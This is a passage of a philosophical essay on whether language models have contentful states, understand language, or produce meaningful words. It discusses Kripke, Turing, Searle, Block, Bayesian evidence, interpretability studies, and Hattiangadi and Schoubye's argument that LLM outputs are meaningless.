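On this view, the brain may be involved in thought, but it can't be all there is to it. Feser defends the argument. If it works, a calculator never really adds, however many right answers it gives, and the asymmetry view has a feature R, being wholly physical, that applies to every computer but not to people.

Ross defends (1) by arguing that if we deny it, we must accept that nobody has ever reasoned validly, including anyone who argues from quus to the conclusion that (1) is false. We teach students that an argument is valid because of its form, so reasoning with no definite form can't be valid. This has some force against Rosenberg, who wants his readers to follow an argument. Dennett could answer that two descriptions of your reasoning may differ only about cases that will never arise, and that your reasoning counts as valid in every case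 you can consider.

Premise (2) needs more than the fact that a machine's outputs fit both plus and quus, because the facts can settle a question that the evidence leaves open. All the bones anyone ever digs up might fit two hypotheses about how many dinosaurs there were, but there was still a definite number. Kripke's sceptic avoids confusing the evidence with the facts by granting us all the facts, and Ross needs to do the same. Once we include the mechanism along with the outputs, the physical facts exclude a great many functions. But they may not supply a standard for calling some outputs errors, so (2) is only as strong as Kripke's point about malfunction.

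It's also unclear how an immaterial aspect would help, since the sceptic can ask what makes it an aspect of adding rather than quadding. If it just is, then it's what Kripke called a primitive state, and he complained that this leaves its nature "completely mysterious". Ross's defenders can fairly reply that an argument may prove that something exists without explaining how it works, but then they need a reason to think that only people have it. If an unexplained fact about meaning can accompany the activity of neurons, we can't rule out that one accompanies the activity of a robot's circuits just by inspecting the circuits. Boghossian is inclined to think that facts about content are irreducible, but that view doesn't settle which things have content.

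*A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues for a more modest claim, that no physical thing can objectively follow a rule of logic or mathematics by virtue of its physical properties alone. If that means the thing's present properties, a naturalist can agree. A naturalist can accept that a calculator's circuits alone don't make it an adder, and say that a person's history determines which rule she follows, just as the designer determines which function the calculator computes.

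### Functions and natural kinds

Burgess rejects that idea, holding that after Darwin, biologists can say what hearts do but not what they are for. But on Millikan's theory, a history of selection or learning is enough to set a standard, and Smith's answer of 28 can fail to meet it. If he learned to add because adding gives the total number of things when two groups are combined, his method fails to do what he learned it for.

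But that history contains only small numbers, so every time adding helped anyone, quadding with a high enough threshold would have helped just as much. The same could apply to Millikan's bees, since a deviant mapping might agree with the normal one at every angle that any bee has ever danced and differ at an angle that none has used.

She can answer that we should look at why the successes happened. Flights succeeded because the angle of the dance matched the angle of the nectar, and that explanation includes no exception for unused angles. Similarly, 20 sheep and 30 sheep make 50 sheep because of what happens when you combine groups, and a clause about numbers over N plays no part in that. This seems right, but she has to assume that an unneeded exception makes an explanation worse, and that this isn't just a matter of taste.

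David Lewis made that assumption explicit. He held that some properties are more natural than others because their instances really resemble one another, and that thoughts are about the most natural candidates that fit how we use them. Instances of adding are all alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, so he calls quadding "worse by a disjunction". Burgess compares the idea to tapping a crystal, which splits along one of its own planes even though the taps are feeble and cover only a small part of its surface.

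Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both the properties in scientific laws and the functions of arithmetic. Others object that you know you mean addition by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about you is simplest. That objection is less serious, because what makes something true can differ from how we know it, just as you know that you are thirsty without checking your blood.

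Lewis's proposal excludes quus but doesn't settle whether "glug" means methane or gaseous hydrocarbon. Methane is perhaps the more natural kind, but both are fairly natural, and it would be strange if a slight difference in chemical unity settled what people who knew no chemistry had in mind. The proposal also applies to machines as much as to people. If addition is the most natural function that fits a person's answers, it is also the most natural one that fits a calculator's, even if nobody designed the calculator. Having a definite function wouldn't make the calculator a thinker, but we couldn't deny that it thinks on the ground that it lacks one.

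### How much belief can bear

When we say what someone believes, we don't expect much precision. If Anna thinks the train leaves at six, there may be no fact about whether a departure at eleven seconds after six would make her wrong, but we can still predict when she'll get to the station.

A reasonable test is whether the remaining candidate meanings agree about the cases that matter. The tribe believes that the marsh contains an explosive gas, whichever of Dennett's readings we choose. Whether they were mistaken about the acetylene depends on the reading, so we should not blame them for an error or credit them with a discovery. The original quus, which stops matching plus at 57, fails this test. If nothing settled whether a shopkeeper meant plus or quus, a customer who bought things for £68 and £57 and offered £5 might be using "plus" correctly. Dispositions and mechanisms do settle that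 question, and a quus that differs from plus only for numbers too large for people to write down will never affect a bill.

Deviant interpretations are harder to defend in mathematics, because people have beliefs about all numbers. Most of us would accept that, for any x and y, x + (y + 1) is one more than x + y. Quus breaks this rule, since 56 ⊕ 56 is 112 but 56 ⊕ 57 is 5 instead of 113. A version of quus with a higher threshold breaks it at larger numbers. So if you meant quus, you are wrong about one of the simplest facts about the function you meant.

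The sceptic can say that by "any" you meant "any below N". But you'd agree, without calculating anything, that what holds for any number holds for a particular number larger than N, and on the sceptic's reading that step is invalid. Each reinterpretation keeps the quus reading by making some other part of your thinking mistaken. Dennett's requirement that we interpret people as rational counts heavily against such reinterpretations, though a determined sceptic will say that the requirement is our choice and not a fact about you.

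Schweizer points out that even the axioms of arithmetic have unintended interpretations. This is a theorem, but it doesn't support the quus interpretation, because 68 + 57 is still 125 in every one of them. They differ from the intended interpretation by adding further "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones. Perhaps nothing in our heads excludes those extra numbers. Our idea of number would then be slightly indefinite, but our idea of adding ordinary numbers would still be definite. The same is true of a program that derives its sums from the same axioms.

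## From fluent language to understanding

Suppose people's thoughts do have content that is definite enough for everyday purposes. Nobody can look at anyone else's thoughts, so we judge whether a neighbour understands English mainly by how well she speaks it. Language models also write English well, but many people say this doesn't show that they understand it. A defender of the epistemic version of the parity argument will ask why speaking it well should show that the neighbour does.

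Understanding a sentence requires at least having a thought about what the sentence is about. So evidence that a system understands is also evidence that some of its states have content of their own.

### The polite convention

Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had recently said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so.

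Turing answers that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that each of us can be sure only of our own mind. Two people are then each liable to believe that they think and the other doesn't. Turing says people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this forever.

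Turing expected Jefferson to back away from solipsism and accept a test. Examiners already use a similar one, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the author says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, and the author replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

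The reply works against anyone who demands certainty, because nobody can be certain about other people either. But someone can reject solipsism, ask only for good evidence, and say there is more of it for the neighbour than for the machine. The polite convention doesn't help here, because it may be worth following whether or not what it assumes is true, and we could extend it to machines without learning anything about them.

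### What we attribute and how we know it

Searle's critics raised a similar point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the other minds reply. They argue that your only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behaviour. A computer could in principle pass the same tests, so if you attribute understanding to the people, you must attribute it to the computer too.

Searle answered that the question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have cognitive states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that computation and its output can occur without the cognitive state, so the state can't consist in them. He added that cognitive scientists assume that minds exist and that we can know about them, just as physicists do with physical objects.

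That is a fair answer to someone who thinks understanding is just passing the tests, but not to someone who agrees that it is something further and asks how Searle detects it. The encyclopedia describes critics who imagine a visitor from another planet. If our evidence that the visitor understands us is the same as our evidence about a robot, our assumptions about our own species are irrelevant, and assumptions are sometimes false. Perhaps we assume that other people have minds because this helps us predict them and get on with them. If so, the same reason might apply to computers.

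Searle discusses a robot that has a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a person. He agrees that we could reasonably attribute understanding to it until we learned that a computer was manipulating symbols by their form. So he treats behaviour as real evidence of understanding, which knowledge of the mechanism can defeat.

The parity arguer will ask why knowing about neurons doesn't defeat the evidence that the neighbour understands, since each neuron also fires without regard to what anything means. Searle's reason is again that she is built like him, and he knows that he understands. This is a good reason to treat her fluency as evidence of understanding, even though it relies on a sample of one, but it isn't a reason to think that something without neurons understands nothing. Turing suspected that many people rely on a weaker argument, that whatever method a machine uses must be mechanical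 and is therefore "really rather base".

### Block's machine

Behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding, and Ned Block showed this in 1981 without relying on the Chinese Room. In his thought experiment, programmers with unlimited time write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far, and types the next line. It could converse sensibly for the whole hour, but all the good sense in its answers would come from the programmers.

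Nobody could build Block's machine, which would look up its replies in a list of conversations. If an interrogator had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a list covering thirty turns would need about 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro sets the machine aside for this reason and argues that anything we could build that passed a rigorous test would have to be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. This doesn't refute Block, who needed only a machine that is possible in principle, but it means we can ignore the list when explaining a conversation that really happened.

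Gilestro gives figures showing that one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, can't be a stored list of all its training text, though models do memorise some passages word for word. Its parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, while the text came to somewhere between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times more. Even a full copy of the text wouldn't be enough to answer users, because they keep typing things that nobody has written before.

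Gilestro acknowledges that compression isn't understanding either, since the program gzip compresses files without understanding them. So a fluent machine might be doing more than looking up answers but less than understanding them.

### The same evidence with different weights

We don't deduce that the neighbour understands English. We infer it because it explains what she says better than anything else we can think of. How strong such an inference is depends on how good the other explanations are, and Bayes' theorem lets us calculate this. If U means that a system understands and F means that it talks fluently, then:

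P(U | F) = P(F | U) × P(U) / [P(F | U) × P(U) + P(F | not U) × P(not U)]

Here are some invented numbers. Before you hear a system talk, you think it is as likely to understand as not, so P(U) is 0.5. If it understands, it has a 0.9 chance of being fluent. The neighbour and the language model then differ only in how likely each would be to talk fluently without understanding.

| | Neighbour | Language model |
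|---|---|---|
| Chance of fluency with understanding | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of fluency without understanding | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Probability of understanding, given fluency | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A person who doesn't understand English could hardly converse in it for an hour. A model has been trained on a vast amount of writing by people who understood what they were saying, so it might produce good sentences whether or not it understands them. The probability of understanding is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or 0.99, for the neighbour and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64, for the model.

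So someone can apply the same rule to a model and a neighbour and reach different verdicts. They can doubt that fluency shows understanding in the model without doubting that it does in the neighbour. The model's fluency is still some evidence of understanding, because it raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.64. It would be no evidence only if fluency were just as likely without understanding as with it.

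This also explains a reaction that Gilestro expects from many readers. Suppose a probe from another world carried a language model identical to one of ours in its behaviour and inner workings, but with no record of how it was made. Many of us would be readier to call it intelligent than our own. That needn't be prejudice, since the training text was our reason for thinking that a system could be fluent without understanding. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence, and asks how much weight it should keep as other evidence comes in.

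Giving the same evidence unequal weight can be an excuse for prejudice, though. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman, because they didn't believe that an African could have written them. Eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson, the future president, still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro notes that people treated her education and reading as grounds for discounting her gifts. He compares only the form of this reasoning with the dispute about AI, not the wrongs. But white poets had teachers and libraries too. If wide reading makes it likely that someone without talent will write good verse, it does so for every poet. To give the same evidence less weight in one case, we need a real difference between the cases that makes the other explanation more likely.

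### Whether people have absorbed language too

People also learn to talk from other people. Discussing the objection that machines never do anything really new, Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If absorbing other people's language makes a model's fluency weak evidence of understanding, perhaps it makes a neighbour's fluency weak evidence too.

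Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about three billion words in seventy years, and would need hundreds of such lifetimes to read the training text of a large model. A person can't memorise enough sentences to imitate fluency for long, so a tourist who has memorised a phrase book gives himself away within a minute. A neighbour can also tell you about the dent somebody put in your car this morning, which she can't have read about anywhere.

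The figure of 0.5 assumes that absorbing text is a likely way to become fluent *without* understanding, but absorbing text might also be a way of coming to understand. The small model that learned Othello from records of moves became better at predicting moves by keeping track of the board. If large models become fluent in a similar way, their training makes them fluent by producing understanding, and 0.5 is too high. If they mostly rely on regularities in how people put words together, 0.5 may be about right. More examples of fluent talk can't settle this, so we need other kinds of evidence.

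### Harder exams

A friendly chat is a poor test of whether a model understands. In a study by Jones and Bergen that Gilestro cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes credulous judges, who talk to a model as they would to anyone, from incredulous ones, who know what experts expect of an intelligent system and look for what is missing. A model without understanding is more likely to convince a credulous judge, so convincing one is weaker evidence of understanding.

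Rapaport concludes that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. That may be true of a model's effects on society, but we still need to know when that judgement is right. In the 1960s, some people wrongly believed that ELIZA, a program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, understood them.

A better exam uses tasks whose answers can't come from the training text. Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one such test, someone puts an object in one place and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes results in which GPT-4 reached human level on published tests of this sort, and the objection that those tests were probably in its training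 data. For another study, by Kosinski, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

Failures can mislead too. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to predict that the person would know what was inside. He took such failures as evidence that the models had no grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors disappeared when the task spelled out what follows from the bag being transparent, so the errors may have come from poor reasoning about transparency rather than about beliefs. These models are several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but the studies show why a test that works for children may not work for machines.

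### Theorems that nobody had proved

AI systems have since passed much harder exams. The determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers is *ad* − *bc*. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, *ad* + *bc*. Both extend to larger grids, and for a 13 × 13 grid each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP.

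The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of this on 23 November 2026, soon after its proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and that OpenAI released another later that day. Both proofs set a minimum on the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n* × *n* grid. Constants aside, Anthropic's minimum grows like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). A polynomial such as *n*³ is exp(3 log *n*), so both minimums eventually exceed every polynomial.

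Mathematicians had been trying to prove this for decades, so the systems could not have copied a proof from their training text. Could something else short of understanding account for their success?

A sceptic might point out that a proof is a series of steps that follow from one another by rule. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Anthropic's proof has a version in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check whether each step follows from the stated assumptions. Lean does this without understanding anything about permanents. So mathematics may be where we should most expect a machine that works only on form to do well.

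Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the sceptic a further argument. Some AI systems make discoveries by generating many candidates and using a separate program to score or check them. Lin says the novelty then comes from the guided search, not from the model alone. Lin's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that a professional would almost never have played.

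But it's much easier to check a proof than to find one. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and a system that tried steps at random and let Lean reject the bad ones would never have finished it. Something had to pick out the promising ideas, so it must have been sensitive to mathematical structure that nobody had yet described. This sensitivity is a large part of what we mean when we say that a mathematician understands a problem. Lin calls the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks "functional understanding", and the 2026 proofs are strong evidence of it in mathematics.

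Such proofs are weaker evidence that a system's states are about anything. Suppose we think a system is ten times as likely to prove these theorems if it understands what it is writing about. The probability of 0.64 from the earlier example, or odds of 1.8 to 1, then rises to about 0.95, or odds of 18 to 1. If we think instead that skill with formulas could produce the proofs just as easily without any thoughts about numbers, the probability stays at 0.64. We can't use the proofs to decide which of these assumptions is right, and they wouldn't show that a system knows what hamburgers are.

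### Looking inside

Block's machine and a person could give identical answers, but anyone who looked inside the machine could tell them apart. So evidence about how systems work can distinguish them even when they converse in the same way.

Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ameisen and colleagues traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first produced internal activity associated with Texas, and then got from Texas to Austin. When it wrote verse, it picked out possible rhymes before it began a new line. Gilestro reports an even clearer case from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 can equal 2. The network at first memorised its examples, but with more training it developed a method based on trigonometry for working out the answers.

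Findings like these make it less likely that the systems are fluent only because they have memorised things. But the findings cover only part of what models do, and Keller and Eisenmann warn that the tracing methods work only for some kinds of prompt. We have no such detailed evidence about the neighbour's thoughts, but we need it less, because we have no good alternative explanation of how she can talk.

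How much inner workings should matter depends on what understanding is. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a distinction between ability-based accounts, on which a system understands if it performs well enough, and model-based accounts, on which it must also have suitable inner representations. Block's machine is a good reason to prefer a model-based account, because on an ability-based account it would understand everything it said. A sceptic who holds a model-based account can still reply that the Texas state merely helps Claude predict text and isn't about Texas. Gilestro calls this sort of reading fair. To answer the sceptic, we need both a map of the network and a theory of what gives a state its content, such as Dretske's or Millikan's.

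### Next-token predictors and next-child producers

Some people think we don't need to look inside a language model, because we already know it is *just* a next-token predictor. They argue that a system with such a simple training goal can't be doing anything as sophisticated as thinking.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer with a parity argument. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, so by the same reasoning, people are "just next-child producers". Since people do think, a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple system. Hussain and colleagues use the comparison to expose the assumption that a system can be no more complex than the goal that shaped it, not as a serious description of people.

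The argument succeeds against that assumption. The frog's food detector and the Othello model both suggest that a simple goal can produce abilities that have little in common with it. People wrote most of the training text with particular aims, so a model might predict the text better if it could work out those aims.

But selection for reproduction also produced bacteria, which understand nothing, so the evolutionary comparison can't show whether a given language model is more like a person or a bacterium. Hussain and colleagues would accept this, because they aim to show only that nobody should take it for granted that language models lack cognition.

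A stronger version of the objection concerns what the goal requires rather than its simplicity. Cojocariu pointed out that a frog goes hungry if it is wrong about food. A model in pretraining, however, only has to match what people write. On this view, R is "shaped by a goal that rewards getting words right, and not getting the world right". People don't have this feature, so premise (3) of the parity argument is false.

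Hussain and colleagues anticipate part of this. They concede that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than text from the internet, and that competition for resources may have encouraged aims more favourable to cognition. They reply that a model might acquire such aims in other ways. They add that developers now train most models further on people's ratings and on rewards for correct answers, although pretraining still uses most of the data and computing power. This second point matters more here, because imitating what people usually write isn't enough when a program runs a model's code and rewards the model only if the code works.

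They also point to theories on which the brain is basically a prediction machine. If those theories are true and a simple predictive goal rules out cognition, then people don't have cognition either. But in those theories the brain predicts what the senses will deliver next, and what actually happens determines the correct answer, whereas in pretraining the correct answer is whatever somebody happened to write. So a critic can accept that prediction leads to understanding and still think it matters what a system is predicting.

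Hussain and colleagues ask researchers to hold people and models to the same standards. That seems right if it means that nobody may count a reason against machines and ignore it in people. But the same performance doesn't have to carry the same weight for both, as the example of the neighbour shows.

### A lack that explains nothing

A sceptic could accept all the evidence about models' performance and inner workings and still say that they lack *real* understanding. Gilestro objects that this hidden lack explains nothing. If a system would behave the same way and have the same inner workings with or without the missing ingredient, no observation of either kind can change the probability that the ingredient is present, so the sceptic will end up believing whatever he believed at the start. Gilestro applies Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose that more things exist than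 we need to. We can't see electrons either, but their existence makes a difference to what we should expect to observe.

This objection also causes trouble for our beliefs about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave just as people do but have no conscious experience. If understanding requires consciousness, and we can't tell zombies from people, then we can't tell who understands English. Natural selection couldn't have favoured those who did either, since predators and mates couldn't tell the difference. Denying understanding to machines by making it harder to observe therefore also weakens the evidence that other people have it.

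One reply appeals again to resemblance. You know from the inside that you have E, and your neighbour is far more like you than a language model is. This is a reason to start with a higher P(U) for your neighbour than for the model, whether or not E affects behaviour.

Another reply is that a difference can be real and open to investigation even if it has no effect on what a thing does. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys as much as a genuine one, but it is a forgery because of where it came from, which the police can investigate. On Millikan's theory, content also depends on history, and we can study a model's history through its training records. Gilestro's argument doesn't count against a sceptic of this kind, who can say what would settle the question. Gilestro agrees that people who think understanding requires a link to perception and action, for instance, are raising a live empirical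 question, provided they say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

The argument is also narrower than the word "understanding" suggests. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and leaves open whether models are conscious or have what he calls grounded semantics. On that definition, a system that does everything an intelligent system can do is intelligent. The definition of original intentionality doesn't mention performance, so we would need a further argument to conclude that such a system has it.

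The remaining sceptic relies on resemblance. Your neighbour is more like you than the model is, which is a reason to be more confident that the neighbour understands. It gives much less support to the claim that the model understands nothing, because you have never been able to check from the inside whether something unlike you understands.

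## Whether the words of language models mean anything

Some sceptics argue that a language model's words mean nothing, however sensible they look, and give specific reasons instead of relying on resemblance. Each reason is a candidate for R in the parity argument, so we can ask whether it is also true of people and, if so, whether it would make people's words meaningless too.

Much of the current dispute goes back to a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus knows no English but is good at finding patterns. It eventually learns to predict one islander's replies and takes that islander's place. As *Agentic Large Language Models* retells the story, the octopus passes for the islander in small talk but fails when the other islander asks for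 help against a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, that is, from strings of symbols with nothing to connect them to the world.

The bear example adds less to the argument than it seems to, because an octopus that had overheard enough talk about bears might give good advice, as could a person who had only read about them. Bender and Koller would still say that the octopus hadn't learned what "bear" means, because it has never observed a bear and couldn't pick one out from other animals. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that no theory of meaning should require this of anyone. We all talk about Plato, though nobody alive could pick him out. But unlike the octopus, people have seen at least some of the things they talk about.

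### What a speaker has to intend

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach a similar conclusion by a different route:

(1) Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.

(2) Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.

(3) So their outputs mean nothing.

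To support (1), Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it's an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." But it's a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect us to judge that what she said is false. If that's right, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

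Intentions settle more than which "bat" someone means. Suppose Sita says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall, is quite tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Any string of letters could also have meant something else. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car, so a speaker has to follow one set of conventions. Wishing to follow the British one isn't enough, since Sita can't say "boot" to Canadians in Toronto and mean part of a car.

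Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that children speak meaningfully without having the concept of a convention, so the attitudes they require of speakers can be implicit. A speaker has an implicit belief about what "bat" means if she has a concept that corresponds to the word and stands for the right thing. She has an implicit intention if a thought containing that concept leads her to speak.

The examples of ambiguity don't show that words produced without such intentions mean *nothing*. Someone writing a grammar book might give "A bat is stuck in the window" as a sample sentence without thinking of either animals or cricket. The sentence would still have two possible meanings. To show that such words mean nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their general claim that without a speaker's attitudes nothing ties a string of letters to one language rather than another.

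### Trying the reasons on people

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend (2) by describing how language models work. Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into pieces called tokens, based on which strings of letters often occur together, so English text is likely to produce the token "ee" but not "aa". Many tokens are neither words nor meaningful parts of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model loses even the information about which units have a meaning.

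But ears don't receive units of meaning either. The spoken word "bat" consists of three speech sounds that mean nothing separately, and the inner ear splits those sounds into frequencies. The written word "carpet" contains "car" and "pet", which have nothing to do with carpets. People understand words because later processing puts the pieces together. There is evidence that models do this too. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) describes experiments in which researchers trained small classifiers on the inner states of the language model BERT. The classifiers could identify each word's part of speech, how words grouped into phrases, and which expressions referred to the same thing.

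The next reason is that the model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. This is true of the input layer, where every token has one fixed list of numbers. It isn't true of later layers. There, a procedure called self-attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the words around it:

new vector = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and a word gets more weight the better it matches the word that the model is updating. Suppose "bat" starts as the vector (1, 1), where the first number is high for words to do with animals and the second for words to do with sport. Let "wings" be (2, 0) and "innings" be (0, 2). If the model gives half the weight to "bat" itself and half to the other word, "bat" becomes (1.5, 0.5) in a text with "wings" and (0.5, 1.5) in a text with "innings". Real models do the same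 with far longer vectors, whose numbers don't have such neat labels, and they repeat the procedure in layer after layer.

Sita also hears the same sound for both meanings of "bat", and she tells them apart by context. The evidence that models do this has limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a powerful classifier may have learned the task on its own, and that a model may not use all the information a classifier can find in it. Still, the fixed vector at the input is no reason to think the two meanings stay mixed up afterwards.

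In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They say there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But when the model produces the word, the question about flying mammals is already part of its input, so the word comes from a different inner state than it would in a cricket report. They settle what Sita meant by asking which inner state led her to speak. They can reply that the model's state isn't a concept, because it doesn't stand for bats. That may be so, but then their objection depends on what the state stands for, not on the model having only one vector for the word.

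A further reason for doubt is that networks of the same design can learn from images, brain scans or proteins. The network receives only numbers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it has no way of knowing whether they encode words or amino acids. Nerve cells are in the same position. The optic and auditory nerves both carry electrical pulses, and nothing in a pulse shows whether light or sound caused it. Nor does it matter much what else the network could have learned. A baby who grows up speaking English could have learned Japanese instead, but it doesn't follow that English means nothing to her. And if a child doesn't need the concept of language to speak meaningfully, it's unclear why a model should have to know that its data are linguistic.

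When people turn their heads, what they see changes, so the pulses from their eyes are related to their own movements. A model that receives only text has nothing like this. This is a real difference, but it concerns what the system is connected to, not whether its signals have labels.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random, but this doesn't seem to make its words meaningless. Its answer may be true on one occasion and false on the next, whereas Sita could word her directions to New York University in several ways and still describe the same route. But people can also leave their answers to chance. A quiz contestant who can't remember whether Shakespeare was born in 1564 or 1565 might toss a coin and say 1565. Her answer would be false, which it couldn't be if it were meaningless. Engineers can also set a model to choose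 the most probable token every time, and it would be odd if changing that setting gave its words a meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that once the coin lands, the contestant intends to say 1565, while the model never intends anything. But some of a model's words come from an earlier inner state, like the rhymes that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose before it began a new line. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that when researchers suppressed or replaced the planned word, the line changed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection of this kind between an inner representation and behaviour, so the model would have one if its inner state represented something.

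### The same text in another country

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. They say that if English and English* speakers wrote the same text, a model trained on either community's writing would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs.

Imagine a country where everything that is red here is green and everything that is green here is red. Its people call red things "green" and green things "red", so they write that grass is green and blood is red, just as we do. The colors have to be swapped as well as the words, because people who swapped only the words would write that grass is red. Suppose we also swap the other words that would reveal the difference, such as some in books about light. A model trained on their writing would then be identical to one trained on ours.

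A sighted child who grew up there would hear "green" while looking at a red lawn and would connect the word with the brain activity that red light causes, so a brain scan could in principle distinguish her from a sighted child here. But a child blind from birth would hear the same sentences about colours in either country and could have exactly the same brain. Nobody would conclude that her word "green" means nothing. It gets its meaning from the people she learned it from, so it means green here and red there.

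Sighted children can be in this position too. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, recall Putnam's imagined planet, where a different liquid looks just like water. Before anyone knows chemistry, a child there may be just like a child here in every way that bears on her use of "water", but her word refers to the other liquid. They also describe a student called Luke, who has read nothing about Peano except a one-sentence article that says he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved it, so when Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If the same article had come from people who used the name for someone else, Luke would be no different inside, but he would have said something about that other person.

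| Word | What is different in the other community | Would a child raised there be different inside? |
|---|---|---|
| "green" | Grass is red, and people call red things "green" | Yes if she can see, no if she was born blind |
| "water" | The liquid looks the same but has a different make-up | No |
| "Peano" | The same stories go back to a different man | No |

For a model trained only on text, the answer is "no" in every row. But if a word were meaningless whenever its user would be the same inside in both communities, the blind child's colour words and Luke's "Peano" would be meaningless too. The example shows that what is inside a model doesn't determine which language it is using, and that the same is true of people for many of their words.

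A sceptic can narrow the reason to the fact that a text-only model learned every word from other words. The blind child has felt grass and tasted blood, so she learned some of her words from contact with the things themselves. People don't learn every word from other words, so the parity argument doesn't apply to this narrower reason. But some models don't either. A model trained on captioned photographs would turn out differently in the two countries, because the lawns in its pictures would be a different colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a system which deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on words such as "file" and "delete". Most of this feedback arrives as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers train the model on it.

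Mandelkern and Linzen describe a person who does have the narrower feature. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and Izzy's only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and responds to brainwaves. Izzy learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen think most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. If so, learning every word from other words doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy also has a human brain and presumably wants to get out, so our reaction may depend on what we assume Izzy brought into the chamber.

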